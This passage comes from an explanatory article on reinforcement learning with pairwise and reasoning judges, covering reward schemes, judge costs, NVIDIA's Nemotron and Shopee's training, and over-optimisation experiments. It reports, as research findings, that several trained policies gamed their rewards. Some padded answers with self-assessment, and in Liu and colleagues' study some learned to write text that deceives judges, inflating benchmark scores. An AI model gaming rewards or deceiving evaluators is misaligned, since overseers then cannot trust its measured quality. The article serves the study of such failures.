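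The judge in these experiments was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traces and then with reinforcement learning. On creative writing, it agreed with the preference labels only 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for a conventional reward model that Jia and colleagues had trained on much more data. Yet the policy trained with the pairwise judge did better on 211 user requests. It scored 3.84, compared with 2.83 for a policy trained with the conventional model and GRPO, and 1.23 for the starting model.

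The policy trained with the conventional model learned to exploit its reward. Its texts were 45% longer than those of the BRPO policy and contained seven times as much explanation of how well they met the request. Early in training, some of its output became unreadable. It still had the highest score in the comparison on WritingBench, a public benchmark, with 8.87 against 8.29 for the BRPO policy.

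When both methods started from a model that had already learned to write from examples, the difference was much smaller (3.93 against 3.69). In a human evaluation of these two policies on 166 requests, the BRPO policy won 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120, a margin that could easily be due to chance. The experiments also changed the judge, its training data and the algorithm at once, so they don't show how much the comparisons contributed.

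### References from outside the group

Jia and colleagues considered using a good answer from an earlier training step as the reference, but expected the policy to outgrow it. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, addressed this by replacing the reference as the policy improves. For each request, they collected answers from the starting policy and four stronger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and sorted them by quality. The policy's answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats the current reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. After a win, the next better answer becomes the reference for that request. The judge, Qwen-Plus, agreed with people about 75% of the time, so the method probably moves to a harder reference too early in some cases, and it never returns to an easier one.

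The method needs only one judge call per answer because the judge sees each pair in only one order. Lei and colleagues always put the policy's answer second. Judges tend to favour the first answer, so the policy has to write something better to win. But DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 favoured the second answer in Wang and colleagues' bias tests, so this order would make winning easier if either model were the judge.

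The difficulty of the reference mattered. In experiments with fixed references, Lei and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 83.71 on WritingBench.

| Reward during training | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 83.71 |
| Pointwise scores | 84.50 |
| Comparison with the starting model's own answer | 86.80 |
| Comparison with Qwen-Plus's answer | 86.98 |
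| Comparison with DeepSeek-R1's answer | 86.15 |
| Comparison with the best available answer | 82.51 |

Training with the best available answer as the reference made the policy worse than it was before training, which Lei and colleagues attribute to wins being too rare. Under GRPO, if each of eight answers has a 5% chance of beating the reference, all eight lose 66% of the time, and the group then provides no signal. If the reference is too easy to beat, every answer wins and there is again no signal.

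Pairwise comparison with Qwen-Plus's answers beat pointwise scoring by about 2.5 points, far more than the variation between evaluation runs. The quality of Qwen-Plus's answers can't explain most of this difference, because the starting model's own answers worked almost as well as references. The pointwise judge saw only one answer at a time, and having any second answer to compare with seems to have made the judge's reward more useful.

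Replacing references during training gave a modest further improvement. In Lei and colleagues' experiments, it raised the average score across three writing benchmarks from 82.17 to 84.49, while mixing references of different quality without a schedule raised it to 83.41.

A reward of 1, 0.5 or 0 still ignores how clearly an answer won. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, keep this information by using the judge's probability that the answer is better than a fixed reference, averaged over both orders:

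reward = ½ × [P(answer is better, shown first) + P(answer is better, shown second)]

An answer identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5, whatever the judge's position bias. The reward also grows more slowly as an answer improves on the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a small improvement in quality adds about five times as much reward at a win probability of 0.5 as at 0.95. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes reward hacking less likely, because the policy can gain little more reward on requests where it already wins. They use Proximal Policy Optimization; with GRPO, normalisation would undo part of this effect by enlarging small reward differences within a group.

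Their judge answers yes or no without reasoning first. A reasoning judge's probabilities are usually near 0 or 1, so the reward would be almost all-or-nothing unless developers averaged it over several reasoning traces.

### Rewards from rankings

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, argue that this loss of gradation explains why their generative reward model produced only a slightly better policy than a conventional one trained on the same preferences, even though it was clearly better at ranking pairs on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The reward was the judge's probability that an answer was better than one reference answer from the policy. In a related test with a judge that rated single answers after reasoning, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

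Their alternative, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), ignores the probabilities and counts wins:

reward_i = α × (number of answers in the group that answer i beats)

With the paper's choice of α = 0.1, the rewards in the example are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. These give the same GRPO advantages as the win rates, because normalisation removes the factor α. In the paper's experiments, α matters only in runs that add a separate reward of 1 for correct formatting. The policy's performance was stable for α from 0.05 to 0.5 and declined above 1, where the format reward counts for relatively little.

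RRC also has a version that counts wins against a fixed set of anchors, which are answers that a reference model wrote before training. The anchors don't change as the policy improves, so a given answer always earns about the same reward. Wang and colleagues present this version as needing less compute, but with their settings it needs more judge calls. They judge each pair once, with the two answers in random order, so comparing all pairs of eight answers takes 28 calls, while comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64. For a group of eight, anchors save calls only if there are three or fewer.

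Even so, the anchor version trained faster. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasoned before answering, with 8-billion-parameter reward models. Scores are in per cent.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| Probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 13.2 |
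| Wins within the group, eight votes per pair | 40.0 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| Wins against eight anchors, eight votes per pair | 41.3 | 11.2 | 11.8 |

The extra calls added little time because the judge ran on several processors in parallel with the rest of training. Anchors may also save time, since the judge can start on an answer as soon as the policy finishes it, without waiting for the rest of the group.

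More judging compute does not fully explain RRC's gains. Using a 3-billion-parameter judge, Wang and colleagues gave the probability-based reward as many judge calls as RRC. The probability-based reward reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, while RRC, which counts wins within the group, reached 36.4%. The extra calls for the probability-based reward repeated the comparison with one reference, whereas RRC compared each answer with seven others. Comparing each answer with more opponents seems to have been a better use of the calls.

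To deal with cycles, RRC can replace the verdicts with the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes (the Kemeny rule). Finding this ranking is slow for large groups, so Wang and colleagues use a shortcut. They fix the order of the pair with the clearest vote, then the next clearest, and so on, discarding any verdict that would create a cycle.

Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair in the example. D beats A by five votes to three, and the other five verdicts are seven to one. The method accepts those five first. They put A above B, B above C and C above D, so the method discards D's narrow win over A. The answers then have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. D now has the lowest reward, although before the repair it tied with C.

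Without this step, AlpacaEval scores were 0.6 points lower with the 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points lower with the 8-billion-parameter one. Scores on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, were 1.3 and 1.5 points lower. All four differences favour this step, but each is small enough to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues don't report how often their judge produced cycles.

Win counts only partly show how much better one answer is than another. Wang and colleagues argue that they do show this, because a much better answer beats more of the others, but groups with very different gaps in quality can have the same win counts. For example, one group of four answers might have qualities of 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 8.7, and another might have 9, 6, 3 and 1. If the judge always identifies the better answer, both groups have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins and therefore the same advantages, so the policy learns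 as strongly from trivial differences as from large ones. Majority voting adds to the problem, because a result of five to three counts as the same win as eight to zero. Using each answer's share of the votes would keep that difference.

### Dropping verdicts that depend on order

One way to avoid training on trivial differences is to discard pairs that the judge can't decide consistently. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, do this for role-playing, where a model answers in the voice of a character. They split each rollout group at random into separate pairs and judge every pair in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, they drop both answers from training. A group of eight answers makes four pairs, so it needs eight calls to the judge.

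The losing answer in each remaining pair gets a reward of −γ, where γ is a constant. The winner gets

γ × (length of the shortest winner in the group) / (length of this winner)

If γ is 1 and the two winners in a group of four have 200 and 400 words, their rewards are 1 and 0.5, while both losers get −1 whatever their length. After normalisation, the advantages are about 1.26, 0.70, −0.98 and −0.98. The longer winner still gets a positive advantage, but a smaller one than the shorter winner.

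The judge compares each answer with only one other, so the rewards depend heavily on how the group is split into pairs. If the pairs in the example are A with B and C with D, then A and C win, and B is penalised even though it beats both C and D. If the pairs are A with D and B with C, then D and B win. Judging each pair in both orders removes only some of the noise, because a judge that chose at random would still pick the same answer both times for half the pairs.

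The full reward includes a bonus for answers that differ in meaning from others in the group, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike. With Qwen2.5-3B as the policy, this method scored 4.99 for staying in character, compared with 4.88 for GRPO with an ordinary scalar reward. Its answers were also slightly more varied, falling into an average of 2.27 groups of similar meaning, compared with 1.98 for GRPO.

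Cao and colleagues tested the value of comparisons by replacing them with a scalar reward while keeping the diversity bonus. The score for staying in character fell to 4.22, but this drop probably overstates the value of comparisons. Without them, the answers formed 7.67 groups of similar meaning, more than twice as many as before training, so training seems to have increased the bonus while making the policy worse at the task. In a fairer test, with no bonus for either method, the pairwise method scored 4.97 and ordinary GRPO 4.88. Comparisons may not explain all of that difference, because the pairwise method also differed in its length control and its removal of inconsistent pairs.

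### What each scheme costs

The table shows how many times the judge must run for one group of eight answers, with one vote per comparison.

| Scheme | What each answer meets | Orders | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs (RLLM) | Every other answer | Both | 56 |
| All pairs (RRC) | Every other answer | One, at random | 28 |
| Pivot (RLLM) | One answer from the group | Both | 14 |
| Random reference (BRPO) | One answer from the group | One | 7 |
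| Changing outside reference (Writing-RL) | One stored answer | One | 8 |
| Win probability against a fixed reference | One stored answer | Both | 16 |
| Eight anchors (RRC) | Eight stored answers | One, at random | 64 |
| Separate random pairs | One answer from the group | Both | 8 |

Judging every pair of 16 answers in both orders takes 240 calls, while comparing one pivot answer with each of the others in both orders takes 30. A reasoning judge may produce hundreds or thousands of tokens per call, so judging the answers can easily take more compute than the policy uses to write them.

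### Using verdicts offline

Developers can avoid running the judge during training by collecting its verdicts beforehand. The policy writes several answers to each request, the judge compares them, and the verdicts become labelled pairs for DPO. For each pair, DPO minimises

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(winner) / π₀(winner)) − log(π(loser) / π₀(loser))])

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the policy makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. It has the same form as the Bradley–Terry objective for a reward model, with β × log(π / π₀) in place of the quality r. DPO can therefore learn directly from the pairs, without a score for each answer.

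In the example, the six verdicts make six training pairs, and no policy can satisfy all of them because they contain a cycle. If the policy could fit the pairs freely, the DPO loss would be lowest with A and B at the same implicit reward and C and D together at a lower one. A's expected wins would then be 0.5 against B plus sigmoid(gap) against each of C and D, where the gap is the difference between the two rewards. This total must equal A's two actual wins, so 0.5 + 2 × sigmoid(gap) = 2 and the gap is 1.10. DPO on all pairs therefore ranks the answers by win rate.

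Developers who keep only the best and worst answers to each request can lose this protection. A and B tie for the highest win rate and C and D tie for the lowest, so the developers might keep A and D. The judge preferred D when it compared those two directly, but DPO would train the model to prefer A.

The labels also omit how clear each verdict was. A six-to-four majority of traces gives the same label as a unanimous vote. DPO treats both labels as certain, so it keeps widening the gap between the two responses throughout training. The policy may then learn a strong preference from a difference the judge barely detected. Bai and colleagues clamped their judge's probabilities because of a similar problem.

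Developers can keep the margins by replacing the single label with the share of votes, p:

loss = −p × log sigmoid(gap) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(−gap)

This loss is lowest when sigmoid(gap) equals p, so a vote of six to four pushes the gap to a small value and no further. A simpler option is to drop close pairs and pairs whose verdict changes when the order is swapped. This removes many unreliable labels, but also the pairs with the finest distinctions.

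Offline verdicts also become outdated because they describe answers that the policy wrote before training. As the policy changes, it may develop faults that were absent from the answers the judge compared. Developers can reduce this problem by training in rounds, with new answers and verdicts in each.

In Wang and colleagues' RRC experiments, online training led to higher AlpacaEval scores than offline training. The starting model scored 27.4%. The offline methods raised this to 29.8% with DPO and 31.2% with SimPO, a variant that doesn't use π₀. Online reinforcement learning reached 33.2% with the conventional reward model and 38.7% with wins within the group. All of these methods learned from the same human preferences, but DPO and SimPO used them directly, on answers the policy had not written. The results therefore support judging the policy's own new answers during training, but they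 don't show how well DPO would do with a reasoning judge's verdicts on those answers.

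## How do developers use reasoning judges to train models?

Most of the reward schemes described so far come from experiments with small policies, but NVIDIA has also used reasoning judges to train released models. Its most detailed account is *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model with 31.6 billion parameters, about 3.2 billion of which are active for each token. NVIDIA first trained the model on examples, then with reinforcement learning on mostly checkable tasks, and finally with a pairwise judge on chat requests.

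### The judge behind Nemotron 3 Nano

The judge began as a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, about seven times as many as the policy. It reads a conversation and two candidate answers, then reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both. It gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and compares the two on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

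NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO on human comparisons from HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena, plus synthetic safety examples, and showed it each pair in both orders. The reward measures how far the three numbers are from their labels:

reward = −10 × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − |error in ranking|

Suppose the labels are scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2. A judge that gives scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 3 gets −2. One that gives scores of 2 and 4 and a ranking of 5 gets −7. J1's basic reward depends only on which answer the judge chose, while this one also depends on the size of the error. But it gives no extra credit for choosing the right winner. If the correct ranking is 3, rankings of 2 and 4 each lose one point, even though 2 favours the right answer and 4 favours the wrong one.

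The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test set rose steadily during training, though NVIDIA shows the gains only in a graph. It chose a reasoning judge because earlier papers had found that such judges generalise better than conventional reward models, which should reduce reward hacking.

### From 16 answers to 16 rewards

The policy generates 16 answers to each request. NVIDIA arranges them in a ring and compares each with the next, which takes 16 calls to the judge instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each answer is compared with two others, once in the first position and once in the second.

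An answer's base reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. The program uses the ranking only when the two scores in a comparison are equal. It then adds 3.5 minus the ranking to the first answer's score and subtracts the same amount from the second's. The table shows this calculation for a ring of four answers.

| Comparison | Scores | Ranking | Scores after the tiebreak |
|---|---|---|---|
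| A with B | 4 and 3 | 3 | 4 and 3 |
| B with C | 4 and 2 | 2 | 4 and 2 |
| C with D | 3 and 3 | 3 | 3.5 and 2.5 |
| D with A | 4 and 3 | 3 | 4 and 3 |

The base rewards are 3.5 for A and B, 2.75 for C and 3.25 for D. Every answer has one win and one loss, so a reward based on win rate would be the same for all four and provide no signal. Using the scores lets NVIDIA get useful rewards from so few comparisons.

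The tiebreak can produce large differences, though. Two answers with equal scores and a ranking of 2 end up three points apart, while answers with scores of 4 and 3 and the same ranking stay one point apart. The rule therefore has its largest effect when the judge's scores and ranking disagree, which is when its output is least trustworthy.

When NVIDIA trained the policy with the base reward alone, its responses quickly became longer. Most of the growth was in the policy's own reasoning, which the judge doesn't see. NVIDIA doesn't consider this reward hacking, because the policy was using more reasoning to write better answers, but chat requests seldom need so much. To discourage it, the company gives each response a length weight:

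weight = 1 − (length − shortest in group) / (longest in group − shortest in group)

The program subtracts the group's average weight from each response's weight, multiplies the difference by 0.5 and adds the result to that response's reward. It does this separately for the reasoning and the final answer. If four responses have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the adjustments for reasoning are about +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28.

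Comparing lengths only within a group avoids penalising responses to requests that need long reasoning. But the shortest reasoning always earns 0.5 more than the longest, whether they differ by 4,000 tokens or by 40. A response whose base reward is in about the top fifth of the group also earns a bonus of 0.5 if its reasoning is the shortest in the group, and another 0.5 if its final answer is the shortest. Length can therefore shift the difference between two responses' rewards by up to two points, while the judge's scores run only from 1 to 5. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

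The finished model scored 67.7% on the second version of Arena-Hard, while a Qwen3 model of similar size scored 57.8%. These figures don't show how much the judge contributed, because the two models' entire training differed.

### What NVIDIA changed in later models

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from the same pretrained model as Nemotron 3 Nano and used the same kind of judge and the same rules for scores and length. To get a higher-quality reward, it compared all 120 pairs of the 16 responses to each request instead of comparing them in a ring. With 128 requests per training step, this raised the number of comparisons from 2,048 to 15,360.

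They also measured the policy before and after training with the judge. The table gives its Arena-Hard scores in per cent.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Pairwise judge | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Pairwise judge | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation from several teachers | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

NVIDIA's judge helped most with creative writing, where the score rose by about 30 points. Part of the gain could be because it and Arena-Hard's judge prefer similar responses.

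The last row shows distillation, in which the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the token probabilities of stronger versions of itself, called teachers. Yang and colleagues emphasise that this took fewer steps. But the 52 steps leave out the earlier training of the chat teacher, which had learned from the pairwise judge, so distillation still depended on the judge.

The finished Nemotron-Cascade 2 averaged 83.5% on Arena-Hard, almost 16 points more than Nemotron 3 Nano. Many other parts of the training had changed too, and the researchers don't report a direct test of comparing all pairs of responses versus comparing them in a ring. The closest evidence that the extra comparisons help is a small experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, in which comparing all pairs worked better than comparing responses with a single pivot.

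NVIDIA's next judge could follow written principles. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the company used these principles to guide the model's behavior on topics such as safety and its own identity, much as Anthropic had done in *Constitutional AI*. NVIDIA used the judge throughout the main reinforcement learning stage, alongside checkable tasks, and again in a final stage for chat.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in their judges, particularly smaller judges, and that having the judges reason reduced the problem but left substantial failures. NVIDIA therefore built a new judge from Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. For each principle, this judge gives two scores and a ranking. It then gives an overall judgment, which is used as the reward. NVIDIA trained the policy in several rounds and looked for weaknesses after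 each. It could then change the principles in the prompt without retraining the judge.

NVIDIA changed the comparisons again in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026). To train the Super model's chat teacher, it compared every answer with one fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, instead of comparing answers in a ring. The reward is now the average of the judge's scores on separate criteria. NVIDIA also penalised long reasoning when training the judge, which made the policy's training substantially faster.

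With a fixed opponent, an answer's reward no longer depends on which neighbours it is compared with. Comparing each answer with the Gemma answer once takes as many judge calls as a ring, but gives each answer one score instead of two. A strong opponent is also less of a problem here than in Lei and colleagues' experiments, where the policy received no reward for a loss, because answers that all lose to Gemma's can still receive different scores.

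The new Super model scored 52.7 on NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, while the much larger Ultra scored 34.3. But Super scored lower than Ultra on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (70.9 against 82.9). NVIDIA had also changed the training data and used an internal chat benchmark to track the teacher's progress, so the new comparison method may explain little of either result.

### Shopee's reward for matching a reference

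The online retailer Shopee trained its CompassMax-V3-Thinking model with a judge much smaller than the model itself. The judge has 8 billion parameters, while *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) gives the model's size only as "hundred-billion-scale". This is the reverse of NVIDIA's arrangement, and NVIDIA's experience with Ultra suggests that using a smaller judge carries a greater risk of reward hacking.

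Shopee based its judge on RM-R1's method but added a tie as a third verdict. The training data combined RM-R1's general comparisons with 19,000 examples from online retail and 6,000 labelled ties. Shopee then froze the judge and used it to score answers to open-ended tasks that have a reference answer. An answer from the model being trained gets a reward of 1 if the judge considers it as good as the reference or better, and 0 if worse. Programs score answers to tasks with definite answers, such as choosing a product category or extracting an address.

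The tie is meant to prevent what Shopee calls advantage flipping. Suppose a conventional reward model scores two equally good answers 0.52 and 0.48, and the group's average is 0.50. GRPO then encourages the first and discourages the second because of a meaningless difference. Under Shopee's scheme, both get the same reward if the judge compares them correctly with the reference.

The disadvantage is that the model gets no extra reward for improving an answer that already equals the reference. A tie counted as a loss in BRPO and earned half a point in Writing-RL, but here it earns the full reward. A reward with only two values also leaves more groups without a signal, and much of *Each Prompt Matters* deals with reducing this problem.

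On Shopee's internal test set, the judge agreed with GPT-4 84.3% of the time, while a conventional reward model agreed 74.1% of the time. (Shopee gives the difference as 9.4 points, but these figures differ by 10.2.) The judge recognised 98.8% of ties, compared with 51.2% for an older 8-billion-parameter reward model. The older model was probably at a disadvantage because it gives each answer a number and has no natural way to indicate a tie. Agreement with GPT-4 doesn't show whether shoppers or sellers would prefer the same answers.

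The final model did only slightly better than its predecessor at writing tasks. Its scores rose from 90.0 to 90.7 for rewriting product advertisements and from 89.0 to 91.7 for rewriting product names, and stayed at 71.5 for improving titles.

### What is public

NVIDIA has released the weights of Nemotron 3 Nano's judge and much of the training data, so outside researchers can test that judge directly. Shopee's evidence comes mostly from internal test sets, so it is harder to check.

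Publications are weaker evidence of how other companies train their current models. *Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's use of model comparisons, but it dates from 2022 and can't show which judges Anthropic uses now. In J1, researchers at Meta trained a reasoning judge, but the paper doesn't show that Meta used it to train a released model.

### A judge of research ideas

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning judge to predict which of two papers would have more impact, then used it to train a policy that proposes research ideas.

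The researchers took 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024 and made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same subfield and a similar date. The paper with more citations is labeled as better if it leads by at least eight citations and at least 30%. The judge reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasons about them and chooses one paper. Its reward is the same as in J1's basic version.

The table shows both-orders accuracy, in per cent, for two Qwen3 models.

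| Test | 4B before training | 4B after | 30B before training | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 58.1 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 65.3 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 70.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 86.3 |
| Citations, biology preprints | 53.1 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 70.6 |

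On the first test, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%, slightly below the trained 30-billion-parameter judge. The pairs are fairly easy to judge. In the main citation test, the more-cited paper has at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. The peer-review test uses only papers from the top and bottom tenths of each year's scores. Accuracy would probably be lower on close decisions.

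Citations partly measure scientific value, but they also depend on how many people work on a topic, how well known the authors are and whether others can reuse the work. Tong and colleagues controlled for some of these factors by testing the judges on pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and published in the same quarter, and on pairs with closely matched topics. The judges still improved by 8 to 12 points in these tests, so fame and broad topic explain only part of what the judges learned.

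The judge is prompted to pick the paper with more citations, which isn't necessarily the better science. In one trace, it picks a paper about a training algorithm over one about generating training data, on the grounds that data methods go out of date faster. That is a sensible forecast of demand, but it doesn't address whether either paper's results are right, which the judge couldn't check from abstracts alone. The labels for the 2025 papers also date from July 2026, so they measure attention over the first 19 months at most, whereas the researchers define taste in terms of long-term impact.

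Tong and colleagues trained the policy to propose follow-up ideas for 4,000 recent papers. The 4-billion-parameter judge compared all the ideas in each rollout group, and each idea's win rate became its reward. For a paper on the limits of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the trained policy proposed a bonus for reasoning that looks promising but has a low probability under the original model.

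Three strong language models then compared the trained policy's ideas with those of the original policy. The trained 30-billion-parameter policy won 81.5% of comparisons by majority vote. A policy trained using a judge with no citation training still won 73.0%, so the researchers got nearly three-quarters of the gain over an even 50% split without the citation labels.

These results show that model judges rate the new ideas as more promising. Nobody carried out the ideas, and model judges can share preferences that people don't have, as in the earlier comparison of short stories. The judge learned from abstracts of finished papers, many of which report results, but an idea has no results yet. The policy can therefore get a higher reward by making an idea sound promising, whether or not it would work.

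### One model as both policy and judge

All these systems train the judge on outside labels, but *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses neither outside labels nor a separate judge. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to a request, then compares all six pairs, giving four verdicts per pair, two in each order. For its writing, the model gets a reward based on how often its answers win. To control length, the method ignores pairs whose lengths differ by more than about 20% and gives shorter winners more credit.

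The model also gets a reward for its judging. The reward is +1 if the answer it chose has a higher win rate than the one it rejected, −1 if lower, and 0 if equal. In the earlier example with a cycle, D beat A but had a lower win rate. The reward for that verdict would be −1, so the judge would learn to prefer A. This makes its verdicts fit a single ranking, but D may have been the better answer.

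Training raised the model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 52.4% to 59.9%, but only to 54.5% without the reward for judging. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 62.8% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. Other models did the evaluating, so the gains do not merely reflect the model's high ratings of its own outputs.

Ou and colleagues infer from the policy's improvement that the judge became more accurate. This evidence is indirect because the judge could become more consistent without becoming more accurate, as in ConsistRM. In SERL, the policy is also learning to write the answers that its own judge prefers. In one test, when the researchers stopped swapping the order of the answers, the judge developed a bias towards the second one, and the AlpacaEval score reached only 54.0%.

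Adding a reward from outside the model limits the effect of such biases. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about audio recordings, and the model compares its own reasoning traces:

total reward = reward for the correct answer + α × win rate in the model's own comparisons

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and α is 0.5, a wrong answer can't receive a total reward above 0.5, however highly the model rates its reasoning. The comparisons then only affect the ranking among traces that are equally correct. The correctness score requires questions with known answers, so it can't limit the judge's influence on essays or advice.

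## What does a model learn when it is trained against a reasoning judge?

When no program can check an answer, a policy can keep raising its reward after its answers have stopped getting better, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this with conventional reward models. Having people rate the policy throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they trained a policy with one of the smaller models, that model's reward kept rising, while the gold-standard reward rose at first and then fell.

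A simple formula fitted the gold-standard reward well:

gold reward = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to zero when d is 7.4. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. A penalty for moving away from the starting point worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving as far but did not raise the gold reward at a given distance.

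### Reasoning judges in the same experiment

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same design to test whether reasoning makes a judge a better reward. Their gold-standard judge, GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold-standard judge's reasoning traces, then went through reinforcement learning, which mainly taught them to stop producing unreadable output.

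The researchers then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps on new requests. Throughout training, the gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 test requests.

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up hacking its reward. The training judge's scores climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the gold-standard judge's scores fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. They also fell when the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, at all four strengths they tried.

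Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving under the gold-standard judge. Their scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies had found a new strategy. With the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores fell, though less than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

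### The pairwise judge and its Arena-Hard scores

Liu and colleagues also trained pairwise judges from Qwen3-8B. The non-reasoning judge was 90.0% accurate and the reasoning judge 94.8%, measured against the gold-standard judge's verdicts. Each answer's reward was its win rate within the rollout group. Training took about six times as long as with a pointwise judge, so they used only one policy, Llama-3.1-8B. As before, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge learned to hack it, while the gold-standard judge rated the policy trained with the reasoning judge highly.

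That policy also did very well on Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table gives scores in per cent, adjusted for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 8B trained with the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 8B trained with a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

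In these results, a small model from 2024 scored nearly as high as o3 and well above GPT-4.1, the model judging it. Without the style adjustment, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%, higher than any other model in the comparison.

But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the answers were not good and that the policies had learned to write text that deceives judges about the quality of an answer. The policy trained with the pointwise judge did this consistently in the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. The Arena-Hard scores therefore measure how well the policies deceive judges and are weak evidence of how well they write or solve problems.

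The deception was hard to stop. The judges already had instructions to give very low marks to answers crafted to win a high score, and several further changes to the gold-standard judge's prompt did not help. The deception also worked on Arena-Hard, even though its judge, GPT-4.1, had played no part in the training and the benchmark uses different requests and a different prompt. The two Qwen policies did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the result also depends on the starting model.

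### Similar judges, very different policies

Liu and colleagues varied how they built the pointwise judges to find out what made the difference. The table shows agreement with the gold-standard judge as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies, according to the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Declined |
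| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Declined |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Declined |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Declined |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation first | 85.9 | Scored very high |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation first, 982 tokens | 89.3 | Scored very high |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation first, 200 tokens | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation first, 43 tokens | 79.9 | Worse than with 200 tokens |

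Agreement with the gold-standard judge was a poor predictor of training results. The 14-billion-parameter judge had the highest agreement in the table when it used rubrics that the gold-standard judge wrote for each request, but policies trained against it still hacked the reward. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than a point, but only the one trained on the gold-standard judge's traces produced policies with high scores.

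Judges trained on longer reasoning traces also led to higher scores. The researchers had the gold-standard judge reason at low, medium and high effort, then trained a judge on each set of traces, which averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. The judges trained on shorter traces also agreed less with the gold-standard judge, so length may not be the only cause. Using an untuned Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge led to only small improvements.

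### Why accuracy on a fixed test predicts so little

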